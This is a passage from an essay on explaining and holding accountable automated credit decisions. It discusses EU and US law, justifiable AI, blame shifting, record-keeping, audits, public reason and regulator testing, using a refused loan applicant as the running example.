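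In other respects, the law may demand more than morality does. Vredenburgh's argument is about institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and CK could have tried another phone company. But if the other companies also bought their scores from Dun & Bradstreet, she could not have avoided the agency by switching. The SCHUFA judgment makes sense for the same reason, since one agency's score can affect a person's dealings with many businesses.

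### A "regulatory fiction"

Górski thinks these rights often achieve little in practice. A company can comply with the law on paper by giving consumers technical explanations they cannot use, and Górski calls this a *regulatory fiction*.

The Consumer Credit Directive does not define the "logic" that lenders must explain. The term could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Courts in several countries have held that people do not need enough information to recalculate their scores, because companies also have legitimate economic interests. Górski argues that source code and exact weights would not help most consumers. Consumers also find the output of explanation methods hard to use, because researchers designed those methods mainly for developers.

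Górski proposes *justifiable AI* as a better standard. The idea comes from the way courts work. Nobody expects a judge to describe the activity of the neurons in their brain, but the judge does have to give reasons based on the facts and the law. In Poland, a court may rely on an expert witness, but it cannot justify its judgment just by saying that an expert reached that conclusion. By the same logic, a bank that relies on a credit score should have to defend the refusal itself. It would set out the facts of the case, the relevant laws and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. The second bank might write:

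> "You moved four months ago. In our records, 12 per cent of recent movers defaulted, compared with 6 per cent of other borrowers, so we consider a recent move relevant to your finances. If you moved for a reason that does not affect your ability to repay, a loan officer will reconsider your application."

This letter is much easier to argue with than the phrase "length of residence". Dana can question the evidence, explain why she moved, or argue that the bank shouldn't ask about it.

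Górski's evidence that explanations are confusing comes largely from lawyers who saw text with the most relevant fragments marked, or similar technical displays. It applies less to a counterfactual in plain words. Górski's own example of the age limit shows that one such sentence can give an applicant grounds to go to court.

Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to catch mistakes. But even a well-argued justification would mislead the applicant if it gave a reason that played no part in the refusal, a risk that technical explanations are meant to avoid. A justification therefore has to start from a faithful account of what the model did, which the standard in Dun & Bradstreet also requires.

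Other researchers have also found a poor fit between legal requirements and explanation methods. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts about explanations in a credit case, and the experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) casts doubt on whether explanations for end users can do what the law requires of them, and warns that people and machines could use such explanations to manipulate readers.

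*How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of people who manage others' affairs. It concludes that each area needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

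### Who answers, and to whom?

Suppose Dana receives the best letter that any of these laws could require. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can question the bank and impose consequences, so the letter would supply only some of the elements:

| Element | In Dana's case | What an explanation of the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who must answer | The bank, and perhaps a credit agency or software supplier | Nothing, unless it identifies them |
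| Information about what happened | How the model and any loan officer arrived at the refusal | The model's part |
| Justification | Why a recent move should count, and why the threshold is where it is | It identifies what the bank has to defend |
| Questions and judgement | Dana, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court examines the answers | Grounds for asking questions |
| Consequences | A new decision, compensation or a fine | Nothing |

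Even identifying who must answer can be difficult. Many people and organisations contribute to an automated decision, and each can truthfully say that others had more influence over it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The bank may have bought its model from one company and its data from another. Ana Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

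This can happen with or without AI. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) discusses an Italian woman who worked for the post office and applied for a Deutsche Bank loan through its BancoPosta service. She complained that the bank, when it refused her, had entered details of her income and debts in a platform it shared with the post office. Italy's data protection authority adopted two decisions on her complaint in October 2026. As the title suggests, an applicant has to know who made the decision and who holds the file before she can contest the reasons.

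The person who receives an explanation rarely has all the powers of a forum. Dana can question the bank and conclude that it treated her badly, but she cannot fine it or order it to lend to her. Her complaint matters mostly because a more powerful body may act on it. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after the bank refused to explain why it had automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit score. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects a much larger fine, €825 million against Uber, with automated decisions that fall under Article 22.

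Accountability can also begin outside the normal complaints process. In the Netherlands, opaque risk assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families who received childcare benefits, and Górski cites research showing that officials followed the tools' results because "computer said so". The tax authorities wrongly demanded large repayments from thousands of parents, who struggled for years to find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had committed grave injustices. Better explanations might have exposed the scandal sooner, but the government resigned only after the inquiry, in January 2021.

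### How explanations help to hold decision-makers to account

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, make the case that explanations are useful for accountability. The paper came out of more than a dozen meetings between lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They looked at what US law asks of human decision-makers and found that explanations generally have to answer at least one of three questions:

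- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases have different outcomes, or two different cases the same outcome?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that investigators can usually answer these questions about an AI system without being told how it works inside. For example, they can test the effect of race by changing only that feature, without seeing the company's code. This is more reliable than asking a human official, since the model will produce the same result every time for the same input, whereas a loan officer may misremember the decision or be embarrassed to admit the truth.

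The paper was too optimistic about the first question. It assumed that developers train models to behave in a fairly simple way around each case, so that an investigator could easily identify the most important factors. Later research found that the common methods for identifying those factors often give different results. The paper's view of the second question has held up better, because an investigator can test a particular change directly on the model. As the paper acknowledges, such a test may still miss discrimination through a proxy.

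Doshi-Velez and colleagues also ask when a decision-maker should have to explain a decision, since explanations take time and effort. They identify three conditions: the decision must affect someone else, there must be value in knowing whether it was a mistake, and there must be reason to suspect that it was. For example, a surgeon who refused to operate because of the phase of the moon would give others reason to suspect a mistake.

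That condition is a problem for people like Dana, who may need an explanation before they can suspect anything. US credit law solves this by requiring lenders to give reasons to everyone they refuse. Discrimination law offers another solution. A complainant usually needs some evidence of intentional bias first, but in areas such as employment and housing, statistics alone can be enough to require an organisation to explain itself. A regulator could apply this approach more widely by auditing banks and demanding explanations from those with suspicious results.

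The law can hold people responsible without requiring an explanation. Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer must compensate someone injured by a defective product, however carefully it designed the product. If strict liability applied to lending, a bank would have to compensate every applicant it wrongly refused, whatever its reasons. Product injuries are usually visible, but wrongful refusals are hard to identify because nobody finds out whether Dana would have repaid a loan she never received.

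### When the blame shifts to the applicant

Explanations can also make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that a post-hoc explanation can shift blame from the developers to either the algorithm or the person affected by the decision.

We usually judge people by the reasons for their actions, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem to have intentions and to deserve blame. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. A company could encourage this reaction by emphasising what "the algorithm" decided. Other researchers call this *agency laundering*, because it lets people distance themselves from a morally suspect decision by attributing it to a machine.

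An explanation can lead people to blame the person affected by a decision, because it gives the impression that the person can control the outcome. When a bank tells Dana it would have approved her loan if she had earned $9,500 more, the refusal sounds like a consequence of her low income. If she applies again and fails, people may think she ignored good advice.

The usual counterfactuals encourage this impression because they change only the applicant's features. The following sentence is just as true of Dana's first refusal:

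> "We would have approved your loan if we had set our threshold at 0.65 instead of 0.75."

A search for the smallest change to Dana's features that would reverse the refusal would not identify the threshold, because the threshold isn't one of her features. But the bank chose the threshold, and an explanation that mentions it shows that the refusal depended on the bank's decisions as well as on her circumstances.

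Lima and colleagues do not test their argument in an experiment. The studies they cite found that people blame AI systems, but not that adding an explanation increases this blame or shifts any of it to the person the decision affects. Their claim about blame is a plausible hypothesis. Their point about the burden on individuals is stronger. Under US employment law, someone who alleges intentional discrimination normally has to prove it. An explanation that seems to make this easier may lead people to expect applicants themselves to expose discrimination by a system they neither control nor understand.

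Withholding the explanation would leave those applicants with the same burden and less evidence. Lima and colleagues themselves consider explainable systems necessary. They recommend using interpretable models over post-hoc explanations and testing explanations with the people who will receive them. They also recommend binding regulation, because a company could otherwise use its explanations as proof that it doesn't need to be regulated.

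### Records of how the decision was made

If a court wants to know who at the bank set the threshold and why, no explanation method can tell it. The bank has to have written this down. Lima and colleagues recommend a framework called *reviewability*, by Cobbe and colleagues, which asks organisations to keep suitable records of the whole process:

- Before anyone builds a model, they record which problem it should solve and how it may affect people.
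- While building it, they record where the data came from, how they trained and tested the model, and who made the important decisions.
- Once the model is in use, they record how staff use it and what results it has.
- When something goes wrong, they record how they investigated it.

In Dana's case, these records could show whether anyone at the second bank had considered people who move to escape violence. If a risk analyst had raised the problem and a manager had dismissed it, the bank would be much more to blame than if nobody had thought of it. The model would refuse Dana in the same way in both cases, so no explanation of its output could show which had happened.

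The bank also has to keep enough information to reconstruct its decision to refuse Dana. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a doctor can usually explain a diagnosis later from memory, but an AI system stores nothing about its decisions unless somebody designs it to. If the bank retrains its model in March and deletes the old version, it can no longer test why it refused Dana in January. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months in most cases. Six months may be too short for someone who first suspects discrimination a year later, though keeping detailed personal records for much longer would create privacy risks.

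Records made at the time are harder to adapt to a dispute than explanations written afterwards. But the bank still decides what to write down, and its staff may become wary of putting doubts in writing if they know a court could read them. An organisation could reduce the first problem by following a standard list of what to record, and perhaps giving an outside body a copy before any dispute starts.

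### Audits and institutions that act for applicants

Audits can find problems that no single explanation would reveal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some forms of discrimination are visible only in statistics about many decisions. These statistics can help a regulator decide which bank to question, but an applicant still needs an explanation of her own case.

Auditors often need information that banks avoid collecting. To check whether a model uses shopping habits as a proxy for race, they have to know the race of at least some applicants. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would let organisations collect this information but use it only for testing.

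New York City's experience shows that requiring audits is not enough. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit for race and sex bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools influence hiring enough to be covered. A job applicant who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it.

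Public authorities can have stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the authorities that supervise the market can in some circumstances demand a system's source code. They could also run tests that applicants cannot. Franke (2025) proposes an institution to act as a go-between for consumers and credit scoring companies, and suggests treating explanations as a public good. Dana has only one letter and cannot know whether others received the same one, but such an institution could compare thousands of explanations and notice that a bank keeps refusing people who have recently moved. It might then take up the issue for all of them.

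For a few systems, mathematical proof can do more than audits or explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a lottery, which is fair because its process is fair, even though nobody can give a reason why one ticket won. Lazar's town could have appointed its constables by a public lottery that anyone could check. Proof doesn't work for lending, because nobody can write down a complete definition of a good loan decision and prove that a model satisfies it.

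### Rules that the public could accept

Records and audits show what a decision-maker did, but a forum also needs standards for judging those actions. Dana and the bank disagree about whether her escape from violence may count against her. If each side only repeats its own principles, the bank's will prevail because the bank makes the decision.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), the computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that decision-makers should justify their systems by public reason, which means appealing to principles that all reasonable people can accept, whatever their other moral or religious beliefs. This applies to a system's values, such as how it weighs a mistaken refusal against a bad loan, and to its assumptions about evidence. The bank could not justify its model merely by saying that it is profitable, since Dana has no reason to care about the bank's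 profits. She would have to take seriously the argument that careful lending keeps credit affordable for everyone.

Public reason is more useful for ruling out some justifications than for choosing between the rest. Almost nobody could reasonably accept a rule that refuses loans to members of one religion. But reasonable people can disagree about whether the bank's threshold should be 0.75 or 0.65, and about whether protecting people who flee violence is worth slightly higher interest rates for other borrowers.

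One way to settle such disagreements is to let legislatures decide. For example, the rule that lenders may use only relevant and proportionate financial information came out of a public process. Dana could rely on it without persuading the bank that her moral view is correct. The rule is vague, but courts and regulators can make it more precise as cases come up. They can do this only if applicants or investigators find out which information lenders use.

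### Testing models like medicines

Grote and Paulo propose independent testing for models, similar to the testing of medicines. Patients often take a drug without knowing how it works, and for some drugs scientists do not fully know either. Patients can still have good reason to trust the drug, because the manufacturer had to show in trials that it was safe and effective, and a regulator examined the evidence. Similarly, a bank might have to show independent experts that its model predicts well and does not harm particular groups before using it on applicants.

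Testing systems before they are used would probably do more than explanations to prevent badly designed ones. Robodebt wrongly spread yearly income across fortnights, an error that a test on a few hundred seasonal workers could have revealed before the government sent any notices. Testing would also protect people who never complain.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Researchers can see whether patients recover with and without a drug, but a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. For a proper trial, the bank would have to lend to some of them at random and accept the losses. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a bank may retrain its model every few months, and its applicants change with the economy. The experts would therefore have to repeat their tests regularly.

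Patients also have more control than loan applicants. A patient can usually refuse a drug, and takes it in the hope of getting better. Dana did not choose the bank's model, and it serves the bank's interests at least as much as hers. Huang and Grote object that leaving safety to experts gives individuals no part in the process. Someone refused by an approved model could only trust the approval, even if they knew something about their own life that the experts could not have tested for. Yaojun's blood disorder is an example, since the model he complains about could be right about 95 per cent of patients and pass every trial.

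Supporters of testing could answer that drug regulation continues after approval. In the UK, for instance, patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator, which may issue a warning or withdraw the drug if it sees a pattern. A similar scheme for automated decisions would let people report evidence from their own cases, which regulators could use to find problems that the original tests missed. But a patient can notice a rash without knowing how the drug works, whereas Dana wouldn't know to report the use of her address unless the bank told her that it had counted against her.
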